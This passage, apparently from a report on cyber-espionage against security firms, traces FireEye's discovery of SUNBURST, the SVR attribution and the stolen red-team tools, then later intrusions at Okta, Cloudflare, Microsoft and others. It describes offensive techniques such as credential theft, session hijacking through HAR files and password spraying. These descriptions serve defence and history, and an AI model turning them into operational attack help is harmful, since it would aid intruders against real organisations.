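FireEye also did not know how the intruders had got in. Its investigators followed every lead, and the earliest trace was always on a server that ran Orion. That didn't prove the intruders had come in through Orion, since they could have reached the server by another route and left the software alone. To find out, the investigators had to examine the software's code.

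The update contained 18,000 files, of which 3,500 were executable programs. FireEye did not have SolarWinds' source code, so its analysts converted these programs into assembly code, a written form of the processor's individual instructions. This produced more than a million lines, which only a specialist can read easily, and in them the analysts found SUNBURST. Mandia told the senators that this was the last place anyone would look for an intrusion, and that his staff looked there only after spending thousands of hours ruling out everything else.

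FireEye called SolarWinds on Saturday 12 December, and SolarWinds informed the government that day. Meanwhile, a reporter who already knew the story had phoned Mandia, who reckoned that it would come out in about a day. On 13 December FireEye published signs that other organisations could use to find SUNBURST in their own networks, and SolarWinds put out a statement. SolarWinds had a clean version of Orion ready within about 72 hours of learning of the attack.

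FireEye's analysts had also noticed that SUNBURST had an off switch. The malware regularly looked up a particular web address, and if the reply fell within certain ranges of internet addresses, it shut itself down for good. FireEye worked with Microsoft and GoDaddy, a company that registers web addresses, so that every copy would get such a reply. Hutchins had stopped most of WannaCry's spread in a similar way. The switch could not remove intruders who had already stolen credentials or installed other backdoors, as they had at FireEye. But it probably shut them out of the thousands of organisations they had not yet stolen from.

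### Naming the SVR

FireEye did not name a country on 8 December, although Mandia suspected Russia from the start. The firm kept a record of the traces that intruders had left in 17 years of investigations, and could often identify a group by comparing a new case with old ones. This case matched none of them, so Mandia argued by elimination. He told the senators that the evidence did not look much like Chinese, North Korean or Iranian spying and was most consistent with Russian behaviour.

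He was blunter a few months later in CyberScoop's *How FireEye attributed the SolarWinds hacking campaign to Russian spies*, where he cited the intruders' use of exactly the right credential for every account and said he saw no nation but Russia doing that. This is suggestive, but it is an argument from style, which a careful service from another country could share. It carries more weight from him than it would from most witnesses because he had been investigating these people since the 1990s.

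The other companies at the Senate hearing differed on how firmly to blame Russia. Smith said that Microsoft had seen substantial evidence pointing to Russia's foreign intelligence agency and none pointing anywhere else. Kurtz said that CrowdStrike could not corroborate the government's view that the attackers were probably Russian, but had no information to suggest that it was wrong. The difference may come partly from what each company had examined. CrowdStrike had worked on the break-in at SolarWinds, where Meyers hoped to find a comment in Russian or Chinese in the attackers' code, but they had removed every such clue. Microsoft had watched the intruders operate in dozens of its customers' accounts, and attackers' behavior is harder to disguise than their code.

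Smith also estimated that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the campaign, a figure Microsoft reached by asking its own engineers how much labour the attacks must have taken. The figure is a rough guess, and a high number suited Microsoft because the intruders had robbed its customers. Even a much smaller team would have pointed to a state, as all the witnesses who addressed the question agreed.

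The US government said on 5 January 2021 that the campaign was "likely of Russian origin". On 15 April it formally named the SVR as the perpetrator in the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021), which also set out new sanctions. Officials said in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021) that the intelligence agencies now had high confidence in the finding. The government expelled ten Russian intelligence officers and put sanctions on six technology companies it accused of supporting the Russian services. GCN (2021) reported that Mandia welcomed the measures as a way of "adding more friction to Russian operations". Russia denied any involvement.

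The April finding is the best evidence available, because intelligence agencies can draw on intercepted messages and human sources that no company has. They have not published that material, so outsiders have to take much of the finding on trust. But FireEye and Microsoft had reached the same conclusion from their own evidence, and no one has made a serious case for another culprit.

Mandia later received a postcard that mocked FireEye's ability to say who was behind the attack. He never established whether Russian intelligence had sent it.

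### Why no government body had caught it

Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate hearing, was troubled that the government had missed the campaign despite its multibillion-dollar security effort, and that a private company had found it. He asked whether the country would "still be in the dark today" if FireEye had not detected the break-in and chosen to come forward.

The government's defences had gaps that mattered here. Einstein, the system that guarded civilian agencies' networks, recognised only known threats and did not scan software updates. The NSA and Cyber Command watch foreign networks for signs of a coming attack, but the law bars the NSA from monitoring networks inside the United States, where the intruders rented servers from Amazon and GoDaddy. Agencies also had trouble learning from one another. Microsoft's contracts forbade it to tell one part of the government about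 a break-in at another, so it had to ask each victim to tell the others.

*SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* (Schneier, 2023) relayed a *Wired* report that the Justice Department had spotted unusual traffic in late May 2020 from a server with a trial copy of Orion. According to *Wired*, the department brought in Mandiant and Microsoft to help, but none of them understood what the traffic meant.

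Two other security firms also came close to discovering the attack. In July Volexity traced suspicious activity at a client to what might have been a bad SolarWinds update. Its founder, Steven Adair, told NPR that the firm cleaned up the client's systems but didn't have enough evidence to alert SolarWinds or the government. About three months later Palo Alto Networks found a backdoor that seemed to come from Orion. It investigated with SolarWinds, but they could not identify a supply-chain attack, and SolarWinds closed the case.

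Mandia said something similar when Senator Susan Collins put Warner's question to him. He said that none of the officials he had briefed seemed surprised, and that he thought the government would have uncovered the campaign eventually. He had reason to be polite, since several agencies were his customers. But the Justice Department's experience supports his first point, and the near misses make the second plausible. If he was right, FireEye found the common cause of activity that others had already seen, which may have saved months.

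Warner's point is a fair criticism of the government, but it gives little reason to credit private firms as a group. Thousands of companies, including FireEye, had installed SUNBURST without noticing it. FireEye's own security product was among those the malware shut down. Mandiant seems to have missed a chance to find the backdoor in mid-2020, when it was helping the Justice Department. After becoming a victim, FireEye caught the campaign thanks to a conscientious employee and about 100 experienced investigators who could drop other work. Mandia acknowledged that most victims have nothing like those resources. A small red-team consultancy can hold findings that are just as useful to a spy, but if it had assumed the second phone was an employee's new handset, it might never have learned that anyone had been in its network.

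## What was taken from FireEye and what it was worth

The intruders stole some of FireEye's documents and some of its red-team tools. FireEye has said a good deal publicly about the tools but very little about the documents, so outsiders have mostly discussed the tools. The tools were useful but fairly ordinary, and the intruders were probably after the documents.

### The tools

FireEye never released the stolen tools or explained what each one did, but it published rules for detecting them, which other security firms analysed. A detection rule has to contain something distinctive about its target, such as a name, a line of text or a command, and this often lets a specialist identify the tool. Bishop Fox, an American company that tests clients' security, analysed the rules within a day and counted roughly 60 tools. Picus Security's *Tactics, Techniques and Procedures (TTPs) Utilized by FireEye’s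 Red Team Tools* examines 60 of them individually. Picus, which sells software for simulating attacks, classed 21 as altered versions of public tools, 5 as tools that work through Windows' own programs, and 24 as FireEye's own work, and could not identify the other 10.

Some of the tools only gather information. GetDomainPasswordPolicy, which FireEye wrote, reads a Windows network's password rules, which helps a tester guess passwords. Beltalowda, a modified version of a public tool called Seatbelt, runs security checks on a single machine. PuppyHound collects data for BloodHound, a free program that maps which accounts can control which machines. A spy who has just got into a network needs this information as much as a tester does.

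Many of the public tools steal credentials. SafetyKatz copies logged-in users' passwords and similar secrets from the part of memory where Windows stores them. KeeFarce takes the contents of the password manager KeePass from memory while the program is running. Fluffy is a version of Rubeus, a public tool that steals and misuses the login tickets Windows networks rely on. Some of FireEye's altered versions did the same work as the originals but looked different to a scanner.

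The tools that work through Windows' own programs get around software like Bit9's, whose lists of approved programs normally include Microsoft's. MSBuildMe passes an attacker's code to MSBuild, a Microsoft program that turns source code into finished software, and MSBuild compiles and runs it. DueDLLigence does something similar with the Windows Control Panel and the Windows installer.

FireEye's own tools were more varied. DShell is a backdoor written in D, an uncommon programming language. Matryoshka installs its payload in stages and hides it inside a legitimate program. RedFlare is a framework that builds malware for Windows and Linux, controls the infected machines and records what their users type. Others create malicious Office documents or change the dates on a file to mislead investigators. Some of these tools were also already public. FireEye said it had released many of the stolen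 tools before the theft and distributed them in CommandoVM, a free package for testers. Picus links to a public copy of SharPersist, an in-house tool that keeps a program running on a machine after a restart.

Bishop Fox concluded that most of the tools were public ones, perhaps with small changes. Picus's figures don't quite support this, since the tools it classed as public or Windows-based make up 26 of the 60, or 43 per cent. But Picus suspected from the names of the 10 unidentified tools that most of them were also altered public ones, and five of those would be enough for a majority. A simple count also gives RedFlare the same weight as a script that reads a password policy. The in-house tools were probably worth the most to a thief, because security companies had not seen all of them before. But both firms found that even these relied on techniques attackers already knew.

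### The flaws they exploited

None of the tools contained a zero-day. FireEye published a list of 16 known flaws that organisations should fix to make the tools less effective. NSFOCUS, a Chinese-owned security company, described what each flaw affected, and half were in Microsoft products.

| Product | Flaws | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | 3 | Gain more rights on a machine already entered (two flaws); run code through the remote desktop service (one) |
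| Active Directory, which manages logins on Windows networks | 1 | Get past the login check and gain more rights |
| Exchange, a mail server | 2 | Gain more rights; run code. Both need a login |
| Outlook | 1 | Run code when someone opens a crafted document |
| SharePoint | 1 | Run code |
| Fortinet and Pulse Secure remote-access devices | 2 | Read files without logging in |
| Citrix Application Delivery Controller and Gateway | 1 | Run code |
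| Adobe ColdFusion | 1 | Run code by uploading a file |
| Atlassian Crowd and Confluence | 2 | Run code; Confluence needs a login |
| Zoho ServiceDesk Plus and Desktop Central | 2 | Upload files without logging in; run code |

All 16 flaws had fixes, and the oldest dated from 2014. Ten score at least 9 out of 10 for severity in Picus's list, so an organisation that had not installed the fixes was in serious danger. The theft added little to that danger, because attackers already knew how to exploit the flaws.

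Many people compared the theft with the NSA's loss of its tools four years earlier. *The New York Times*, quoted in Schneier's *FireEye Hacked*, called it the biggest known theft of security tools since then. The newspaper thought the NSA's tools had probably been more useful, because the government builds purpose-made weapons, while FireEye had essentially built its tools from malware it had seen in attacks. Picus also compared the two thefts, and noted that the NSA's tools included zero-days, which led to WannaCry and NotPetya.

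The zero-days explain only part of the difference. EternalBlue did enormous damage even though Microsoft had already fixed the flaw, because the leak gave everyone a working exploit that very few people had before. FireEye's tools applied methods that other red teams already used, and anyone could download an exploit for the Active Directory flaw. As far as anyone knows, the thieves also kept FireEye's tools to themselves.

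NSFOCUS was more worried, calling the stolen tools a time bomb and expecting them to become a major threat whether the thieves used or published them. That seems exaggerated as a warning about use by a state that could already tamper with SolarWinds' updates. It is more reasonable as a warning about publication, since a ready-made collection would have saved less skilled attackers a lot of work.

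### The published rules

Any organisation could load FireEye's detection rules into its own security software. The rules would catch FireEye's testers as well as a thief, so the firm gave up much of the tools' value to make them less useful to whoever had stolen them.

FireEye set up its public repository of detection rules on 3 December, five days before it announced the theft, which let it release the rules with the news. NSFOCUS counted 311 rules in the first release: 165 for Yara, which searches files for patterns; 88 indicators of compromise (IOCs), which describe traces that a tool leaves on a machine; 34 for Snort, which inspects network traffic; and 24 for ClamAV, a free antivirus program. By late February 2021, according to Mandia, the total had passed 500. In its notes, FireEye (2020) separated rules that should work with little adjustment from those that each user would have to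 tune, and warned that it guaranteed none of them.

Other companies soon used the rules. Palo Alto Networks, a competitor, added protections to its products and searched the logs of one product's customers for signs of the tools. The Department of Homeland Security also adopted the rules. NSFOCUS advised other firms that hold attack tools to encrypt them, limit who can open them and check the access logs for anything odd. Encryption would protect the tools from a thief who copied the files without the key. FireEye's intruders logged in as employees, though, and encryption would do much less against such intruders if those employees could open the tools.

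In SANS Internet Storm Center's *Writing Yara Rules for Fun and Profit*, John Bambenek explained that detection rules are easy to evade if they look for the text a program shows to users or the metadata left over from building it, because almost anyone can change those. Changing the program's working code without breaking it takes a good understanding of the program. Many of FireEye's rules looked for text or metadata, and Bambenek expected such rules to work for only a short time.

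One of FireEye's rules for detecting Rubeus checks that a file is a Windows program and then looks for a long identifier, which Microsoft's programming tools copy from the project's files into the finished program. The identifier probably has nothing to do with how Rubeus steals tickets. A thief can replace it to evade the rule, and Rubeus will still work.

Bambenek didn't think FireEye had been careless. He suspected it had written many of the rules to identify attackers, which was one of its specialities, and incidental text is useful for that. For example, a programmer who writes "colour" instead of "color" gives investigators a small clue. But most organisations only wanted to know whether someone was using the stolen tools against them, and for that they needed rules that matched what the tools did.

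Even so, the rules made the theft less useful. The thief had to review and alter the tools before using them safely, which removed part of the advantage of stealing finished ones.

### Whether anyone has used the tools

FireEye said on 8 December that it had seen no sign of anyone using the stolen tools. CISA's alert *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* said the agency had received no reports of malicious use either, but warned that an attacker could use the tools to take control of systems. Mandia told the House committees on 26 February 2021 that FireEye still had no evidence of use. No public report since then appears to have linked the stolen copies to an attack.

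It would be difficult to tell if someone had used the stolen tools. An attacker who had altered them could have evaded many of the detection rules. An alert would also be weak evidence, because some of the rules match the public versions of the tools. The Rubeus rule matches the identifier of the public project, so it will flag anyone who downloads Rubeus and runs it unchanged. Picus noted that attackers often use tools of this kind.

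Many organisations were watching for the tools, so the lack of reports makes it very unlikely that they were released publicly or used in a large wave of attacks. Palo Alto Networks had predicted as much in December, reasoning that a sophisticated group had taken the tools and had not released them. The SVR could still have used them quietly a few times.

### What the intruders were after

On the simplest view, the tools were worth little to the people who took them. An intelligence service that could put a backdoor into SolarWinds' software had little need for FireEye's copy of Rubeus. FireEye said it did not believe the theft would greatly advance the attacker's abilities. The company had an obvious reason to play down the loss, but Bishop Fox had no such reason and found nothing particularly alarming in the detection rules FireEye published for the tools. Palo Alto Networks thought the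 intruders and their methods were a bigger threat than anything they had taken.

Some early commentators valued the tools more highly. Mike Chapple, who teaches at the University of Notre Dame, said on the day of the announcement that FireEye's work on major break-ins let it collect one of the most complete sets of "cyberwarfare tools" in the world (Sebenius, 2020, *Cybersecurity firm FireEye discloses that it was hacked, sending its shares spiraling*). The rules FireEye published do not suggest a collection of that quality.

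The thieves could also have used the tools to disguise their attacks. In The Record's *What We Know So Far About the FireEye Breach*, Brandon Hoffman of the security company Netenrich suggested that they would use them to cover their tracks and save their own custom tools for special attacks. This makes sense because spies risk losing a tool each time they use it, as the NSA may have lost DoublePulsar. An attack with FireEye's tools would not have looked Russian, and a FireEye client that noticed one might have taken it for an authorised test.

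But this disguise would work only while nobody knew about the theft. After FireEye announced it, and even more after the US government blamed the SVR, an attack with the in-house tools would have pointed to Russia. Spies can also get much of the same cover without stealing anything. The Record notes that state-backed groups were already using Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack framework popular with red teams, which makes it easier for them to deny involvement. The intruders may have wanted a disguise, since they presumably hoped to stay hidden for longer than they did. But there is no direct evidence that they wanted one, and they can't have got much use out of it.

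There is better evidence that the intruders mainly wanted information about FireEye's government customers. FireEye told investors so in a stock-market filing, which Board Cybersecurity (2020) reproduces. The filing fits Mandia's account of the intruders' keyword searches and of the employees they picked out, most of whom did government work. Nearly all of this evidence comes from FireEye, but the firm had little to gain by announcing that a foreign state had sought information about its government customers.

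A spy might go to a contractor for such information because the agency itself is better defended. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2021), Brad Smith of Microsoft said that intruders look for outside companies whose staff have passwords to a government network. He was speaking about the campaign's victims in general. FireEye has not said what information it held about these customers, or whether any of it would have helped someone break into their networks.

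If the intruders came for government information, the tools were probably a secondary goal. Mandia told the senators that once the group had a victim's email and documents, it took other things depending on the victim, often software or source code. At Microsoft it got access to source code, and FireEye's equivalent was its red-team tools. But FireEye's filing said the intruders had "targeted" certain tools, so they did not just come across them by chance.

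Security researcher Florian Roth thought the real prize might have been FireEye's confidential research on hacking groups. In *FireEye Breach*, Tkachenko quotes him as saying that the firm knew more about some of these groups than most countries' intelligence services did. Tkachenko adds that a thief with this research could imitate other groups or even take over their servers. Smith told the senators that the intruders probably targeted technology companies partly for counter-intelligence, to learn what their pursuers knew. This fits what the spies inside Kaspersky looked for in 2015. FireEye has published nothing showing that its intruders took such research, but its assurances did not clearly cover its analysts' reports.

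The government search therefore has the most evidence behind it and is compatible with Roth's suggestion. Mandia concluded, according to CyberScoop, that software and security companies were "absolutely fair game for espionage".

### The clients' records

FireEye's clients had more reason to worry about their own records than about the tools. On 8 December the firm said it had seen no evidence that the intruders took data from the primary systems holding customer information from its incident-response and consulting work, which included red-teaming. It promised to contact customers directly if it found that their information had been taken. The public record therefore does not show that the intruders stole the findings of red-team exercises along with the tools.

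FireEye gave this assurance before the investigation was finished, and limited it to the "primary systems". The intruders had also been searching email and documents in Office 365. Consultants often email drafts and reports to one another, so a search for an agency's name could have turned up findings even if no one had touched the copies in the main store. Some news coverage missed this limit. Cybersecurity Dive, for example, wrote that FireEye had no evidence that the attacker had "exfiltrated data", although the intruders had taken the tools.

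Mandia's written statement to the House committees in February did not mention client records. FireEye may have found nothing more to report. If it did learn that a client's findings were taken, it would have told the client privately, and the public might never have known.

Such a loss could have mattered for a long time. George Kurtz of CrowdStrike told senators that intruders like these store and index what they take so they can search it again when they receive new orders. The day after the announcement, Clive Robinson, a reader of Schneier's blog, suggested that FireEye's reports on government networks were probably worth more than its tools. He had no inside knowledge, but he was very likely right. FireEye published rules for detecting its stolen tools, but it could not have published anything similar for stolen findings without exposing the clients they described.

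### The disclosure and its reception

FireEye filed its notice to investors at 4:01 p.m. New York time, just after the stock market closed. According to Sebenius, the shares ended the day at $15.52 and fell as low as $14.00 in late trading, a drop of 9.8 per cent. Mandia also mentioned the lawsuits that companies face when they announce a break-in. FireEye therefore accepted a financial cost by disclosing the break-in when it had no legal duty to do so.

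Much of the industry praised FireEye's response. Palo Alto Networks called the release of the rules "a class act" and said it went beyond what companies had done in the past. Bishop Fox hoped other organisations would follow the example, and Microsoft commended FireEye for disclosing the theft. Some of this was professional courtesy from firms that could easily be the next victims, and several of them used the occasion to recommend their own products. But FireEye deserved the praise, at least on the tools, since RSA and Bit9 had been much less open about their losses.

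FireEye's first account was less reliable about the attack itself. Mandia wrote on 8 December that the attackers had tailored their "world-class capabilities specifically to target and attack FireEye". Within a week it was clear that FireEye had installed the same backdoor as thousands of other organisations. Mandia wasn't entirely wrong, because the intruders did adapt their later steps to each victim, but his wording would have led readers to think that FireEye had been singled out. When he repeated the claim in his statement to the House, he added "and their other victims" in brackets.

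Cybersecurity Dive questioned how clients could trust a security firm that could not protect itself, and some of Schneier's readers made the same point more rudely. Steve Grobman, the chief technology officer of McAfee, told The Record that a state with advanced methods can break into even a well-defended security company. The intruders also got into Microsoft and federal agencies, which supports his claim. But his answer doesn't help clients much, because if a determined state can steal any firm's records, clients have more reason to care how much the firm keeps.

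Mandia proposed requiring firms that investigate break-ins to pass technical warnings quickly and confidentially to a single agency, and to disclose the breach publicly later, once they knew what had been lost. He argued that fear of lawsuits otherwise delays the warnings by months. Warner was open to giving companies some legal protection in return for reporting, but he did not want it to excuse carelessness. He gave the example of Equifax, the credit-reporting company, which he said had neglected even basic precautions.

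## Attacks on other security firms since FireEye

On 15 December 2020, two days after FireEye published the signs of SUNBURST, Microsoft warned Malwarebytes and CrowdStrike that someone had misused accounts connected to them. It gave Mimecast a similar warning in January 2021. Spies, criminals and unidentified attackers have since targeted several more security firms. Unlike FireEye, none of these firms reported losing attack tools. The intruders mostly wanted access to the firms' customers, though in one case the SVR wanted to learn what investigators knew about it.

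### Mimecast, Malwarebytes and CrowdStrike

Mimecast, which filters, archives and backs up other companies' email, had installed the version of Orion that contained SUNBURST. Some of its products access customers' mailboxes in Microsoft's cloud using a certificate, a digital file that proves to Microsoft's servers that the program belongs to Mimecast. The SVR stole the certificate and, as Mimecast (2021) reported, used it to connect to the Microsoft accounts of a "low single-digit number" of customers. According to INCIBE's *A threat actor commits a Mimecast certificate* (2021), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, 10 per cent of Mimecast's customers used this type of connection. The intruders therefore seem to have passed over most of the mailboxes they could have opened, as they did most of the networks that had installed SUNBURST.

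Mimecast had not noticed, but Microsoft saw someone using the certificate from internet addresses that did not belong to Mimecast. Mimecast then issued a new certificate and contacted the affected customers, and Microsoft disabled the old one after most of them had switched. With help from Mandiant, Mimecast later found that the intruders had downloaded some of its source code. They might also have taken encrypted passwords that American and British customers had stored with Mimecast so that its service could connect to their systems. Mimecast did not know of anyone misusing the passwords but told those customers to change them.

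Mimecast said it had no evidence that the intruders had read the email it stored for customers. That statement did not cover the mailboxes stored by Microsoft, which the certificate gave access to.

Malwarebytes, an American antivirus company, did not use Orion. The intruders reached its email through an old email-protection program that the company had stopped using but that could still read staff mail. Programs in Microsoft's cloud can have their own accounts and permissions. The intruders added a certificate they had made to this program's account, logged in as the program and requested messages from Microsoft's servers. Malwarebytes (2021) concluded that they had reached only "a limited subset of internal company emails". The company also checked its source code and build process, and took apart its own finished software, to look for a backdoor like the one planted at SolarWinds, but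 found nothing.

Someone took control of an account that a reseller used to manage CrowdStrike's Microsoft Office licences. Several months before the warning, that account made odd requests to Microsoft's cloud over 17 hours, including an attempt to read email, which failed because CrowdStrike did not use Microsoft's email service. The method and timing fit the SVR, and Malwarebytes mentioned the attempt alongside its own break-in, but CrowdStrike (2020) could not say who was responsible and knew of no connection with SUNBURST. The company complained that Microsoft's tools made it hard for customers to see which resellers had access to their accounts.

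### Okta's support files

Okta runs logins for other companies, so that employees can log in once and open all the programs they need for work. When something goes wrong, a customer may send Okta's support staff a HAR file, a recording of the data exchanged between a browser and a website. The file can contain an administrator's login token, and anyone who opens it while the token is valid can take over the administrator's session.

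An intruder had access to files in Okta's customer support system from 28 September to 17 October 2023. According to Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, the intruder reached files belonging to 134 customers, fewer than 1 per cent of the total, and took over sessions at five of them. Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, traced the break-in to a service account, an account meant for a program rather than a person. An employee had signed in to a personal Google account on a work laptop, and the service account's password had been saved there. Okta thought the intruder had most likely broken into that Google account or one of the employee's own devices.

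Okta's customers noticed the intrusion before Okta did. 1Password, which makes a password manager, reported suspicious activity on 29 September, a day after the intrusion began. Okta suspected that 1Password had been infected with malware or phished. BeyondTrust, which controls administrators' access to sensitive systems, made a similar report on 2 October, and a third customer did so on 12 October.

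During this time, Okta was searching its logs for someone opening support cases and the files attached to them. The intruder had instead downloaded files from a separate list, and the system recorded those downloads as a different kind of event. Okta found them only after BeyondTrust supplied an IP address that the intruder had used. It disabled the service account on 17 October, 18 days after 1Password's report. A customer who suspects that its security supplier has been breached may therefore need to bring its own evidence, which 1Password and BeyondTrust were unusually well equipped to do.

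The breach was wider than Okta first said. In *October Customer Support Security Incident*, Bradbury wrote that the intruder had downloaded the names and email addresses of nearly everyone who used the support system. Okta's staff had recreated the intruder's downloads and noticed that one of the originals was much larger than their copy. The intruder had removed a filter before running that report. Many of the people on the list were administrators, who are attractive targets for phishing. Okta did not name the attacker.

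### Four credentials at Cloudflare

The last of the five customers was Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites. In October 2023 it believed it had stopped the attack and said so in a blog post. Cloudflare set out to replace the thousands of credentials exposed by the Okta theft, but it missed four because staff wrongly believed they were no longer in use.

The intruder began trying those four on 14 November. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by the Cloudflare executives Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes a selective search. The intruder opened 202 of the company's 194,100 internal wiki pages and 36 of its about two million tickets, which staff use to track bugs and other jobs. Some of the tickets dealt with software vulnerabilities, ways around two-factor authentication, and Cloudflare's response to the Okta theft. The intruder also prepared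 76 collections of source code for download, nearly all about how the company ran its network, made backups and controlled access. Cloudflare could not tell whether the code had left its server, and assumed that it had.

After consulting other companies and government, Cloudflare concluded that a state had probably carried out the intrusion to gain lasting access to its global network, but it named no country. The intruder ignored customer data and read about passwords, remote access and configuration, which supports the conclusion about motive but is weaker evidence of who the intruder was. Cloudflare found no sign that the intruder had reached the global network or any customer's data.

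On 22 November Cloudflare's intruder installed Sliver, a free framework that red teams also use, to keep control of a server, and the next day added one of the stolen accounts to a group of administrators. An automatic alert reached the security team two minutes later, and the team disabled the account 35 minutes after that. FireEye's intruders had also given themselves away by registering a second phone to secure their access. But such an alert is not a complete defence. Cloudflare's intruder had created a new user account a week earlier, and nobody had stopped it.

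Cloudflare spent more than a month cleaning up. It replaced over 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems, and wiped and restarted every machine in its network. The intruder had tried and failed to access a data centre in São Paulo that was not yet in use, so Cloudflare sent the equipment back to its manufacturers for inspection. They found no sign of intrusion, but Cloudflare replaced the equipment anyway.

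### The SVR reads Microsoft's mail

In late November 2023 the SVR broke into Microsoft's corporate email through an old test account. The account had no two-factor authentication and was in a part of Microsoft's cloud that the company did not use for real work. According to Microsoft's (2024) guidance for other defenders, the intruders used password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. They kept the number of attempts low to avoid locking any accounts, and connected through home internet lines so that their addresses looked ordinary and kept changing.

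The attackers used the test account to reach an old test program that still had extensive rights in Microsoft's corporate systems. They created new programs, created a user to approve them, and used the old program to grant them access to staff mailboxes. Malwarebytes had lost mail through a forgotten program in much the same way, and Microsoft had warned it. Microsoft therefore knew about the technique, but its staff had evidently not found every old account that was vulnerable to it.

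The intruders took email from senior executives and from security and legal staff. In its first announcement, on 19 January 2024, Microsoft (2024) said they had started by looking for information about Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for the SVR's hackers. This is the clearest public case of a spy service breaking into a company to read about itself. Because the SVR also broke into FireEye, the case makes it more believable that the intruders there mainly wanted FireEye's research on hacking groups, as Florian Roth suggested, but it does not prove that the SVR had the same aim three years earlier.

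Microsoft discovered the break-in on 12 January, about seven weeks after it began, by studying records of how programs had been reading its mailboxes. At first it had no evidence that the intruders had reached source code or customers' systems. Microsoft (2024) reported that by 8 March they had used information from the stolen mail to get into some of its source code and internal systems. They were also trying to use passwords and other secrets that customers had emailed to Microsoft. Microsoft still had no evidence that they had broken into the systems it ran for customers.

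Some of the stolen messages were between Microsoft and US government agencies. In April, CISA called the theft a "grave and unacceptable risk" in *ED 24-02*, an emergency order to civilian agencies. The agencies had until the end of the month to work out what the messages contained and reset any exposed logins. Microsoft agreed to supply details such as which messages held credentials, but the agencies had to assess the contents themselves. The Peace Corps, the American volunteer agency, fixed a weakness after Microsoft notified it, according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2024). The break-in also exposed more than a dozen state agencies and public universities in Texas.

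FireEye's assurance to its clients in 2020 did not cover records in its email, and Microsoft's case shows how much such a gap can matter. People email secrets to a supplier when they need help quickly, and a thief who searches the supplier's mail can find those secrets even if the main database is well guarded.

### SentinelOne's account of itself

In 2025, SentinelOne published two unusually detailed reports on attempts against it by China-linked groups, North Koreans looking for jobs, and criminals who wanted to use its software. It found no evidence that any intruder had got into its own systems.

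In October 2024 someone repeatedly connected to several of SentinelOne's internet-facing servers. The company routinely monitors traffic to these servers and spotted the connections quickly. SentinelOne's researchers judged in *Follow the Smoke* that the visitor was only checking which servers would respond, probably to prepare for something later. They linked the machines involved to an intrusion that month at a South Asian government body that provides computer services. They also found that someone had registered a web address imitating SentinelOne's name in October 2023, in the same second as an address used in that intrusion. The same people, or a contractor who ran their equipment, may therefore have been preparing to impersonate the company a year before the probing.

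The attack on a supplier went further, infecting an outside company that managed hardware for SentinelOne's staff with ShadowPad, a backdoor that several suspected Chinese groups share. SecurityWeek's *Chinese Espionage Crews Circle SentinelOne in Year-Long Reconnaissance Campaign* described this company as the contractor that handled employees' laptops. Anyone who could tamper with a laptop before an employee received it could bypass most of SentinelOne's defences. SentinelOne checked its hardware, software and network and found no sign of tampering. It could not tell whether the intruders were targeting only the supplier or also meant to reach its clients. It first dated the break-in to 2024 and later to the beginning of 2025.

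SentinelOne found the infected supplier during a wider search for ShadowPad. Using data from its customers' machines and records of traffic to the malware's control servers, it counted more than 70 victims between July 2024 and March 2025. They included manufacturers, government bodies, banks, telecoms companies and research organisations around the world. SentinelOne suspected that the intruders had most often got in through gateway devices made by Check Point, another security company. Because the victims were so numerous and varied, the supplier's connection with SentinelOne may well have been a coincidence.

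SentinelOne's researchers were highly confident that groups linked to China were behind both the probing and the ShadowPad infections, but much less sure which groups. Chinese groups often share malware and rented machines, and may pass access to one another. In a related break-in at a European media organisation, SentinelOne saw signs of a suspected contractor for China's Ministry of State Security that specialises in breaking into networks and is thought to pass the access to others. If so, one group may probe a security firm and a different group may later steal from it.

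The North Korean attempts were far more numerous. SentinelOne tracked about 360 fake identities and more than 1,000 job applications that it tied to North Korea's scheme for placing IT workers in Western companies. Some of the applications were for jobs on the team that researches hackers. The company's recruiters had already been weeding out fake applicants on their own, and its researchers began corresponding with some of them to learn how the scheme worked. The scheme earns wages that its organisers launder through front companies, so most of the applicants probably wanted a salary rather than SentinelOne's secrets. Anyone hired this way would still have had access that an outside intruder has to steal.

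Criminals wanted SentinelOne's software itself. Leaked messages from Black Basta, a ransomware gang, showed its members testing that software and three competitors' products before launching attacks. Other gangs offered $20,000 or more to employees of targeted companies for inside help. A group called Nitrogen imitated real companies' websites and email addresses, then bought genuine licences from small resellers that did not check their customers carefully. None of these methods required breaking into SentinelOne, so a security firm has to monitor its sales as well as its servers.

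### Tokens and source code, 2025 and 2026

Thieves have also reached several security firms at once through a shared supplier. In August 2025 someone stole access tokens from Drift, a website chat tool owned by Salesloft. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept customer records, and the tokens gave access to those records. The thieves copied data from hundreds of companies, including the security providers Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks, Zscaler and Proofpoint. They then searched the support cases in that data for passwords and keys. Cloudflare, which learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft, found 104 access tokens belonging to its customers or staff in the copied data and replaced them. Nobody has publicly shown that a state was responsible.

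In a similar theft in 2026, a group called Icarus broke into Klue, a service that companies use to study their competitors, and stole its customers' tokens, according to ThaiCERT's *LastPass Confirms Customer CRM Data Exposure Following Supply Chain Attack*. It used the tokens to copy records, including customers' names, addresses and support cases, from the Salesforce account of LastPass, another maker of password managers. As with Okta, the thieves found support records useful because customers describe their problems in them.

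CrowdSec, a French company, had its source code copied through the account of an employee who had just left. In May 2026 attackers put malicious versions of TanStack, a popular set of building blocks for web programs, on the site where programmers download it. These versions stole the credentials on any machine where they were installed. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reported that the former employee's laptop was among those affected. CrowdSec had left his account open on GitHub, where programmers store source code, so that he could finish some work. On 22 May someone used it to copy about 170 private collections of code. The TanStack attack also reached devices at the AI developers OpenAI and Mistral.

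CrowdSec closed the account three days later without knowing about the theft. It found out in September, when the code appeared on an online forum. The company's users share reports of attacks and in return receive a list of internet addresses to block. The stolen code revealed how many reports it takes to put an address on that list, which could help someone trick CrowdSec into blocking a harmless one. CrowdSec thought this would still be very expensive, because the attacker would need dozens of trusted users on dozens of separate networks. It also said it could change the thresholds. Only 83 users' email addresses leaked. CrowdSec has not identified the thief, although posting the code publicly looks more like the work of a criminal than a spy.

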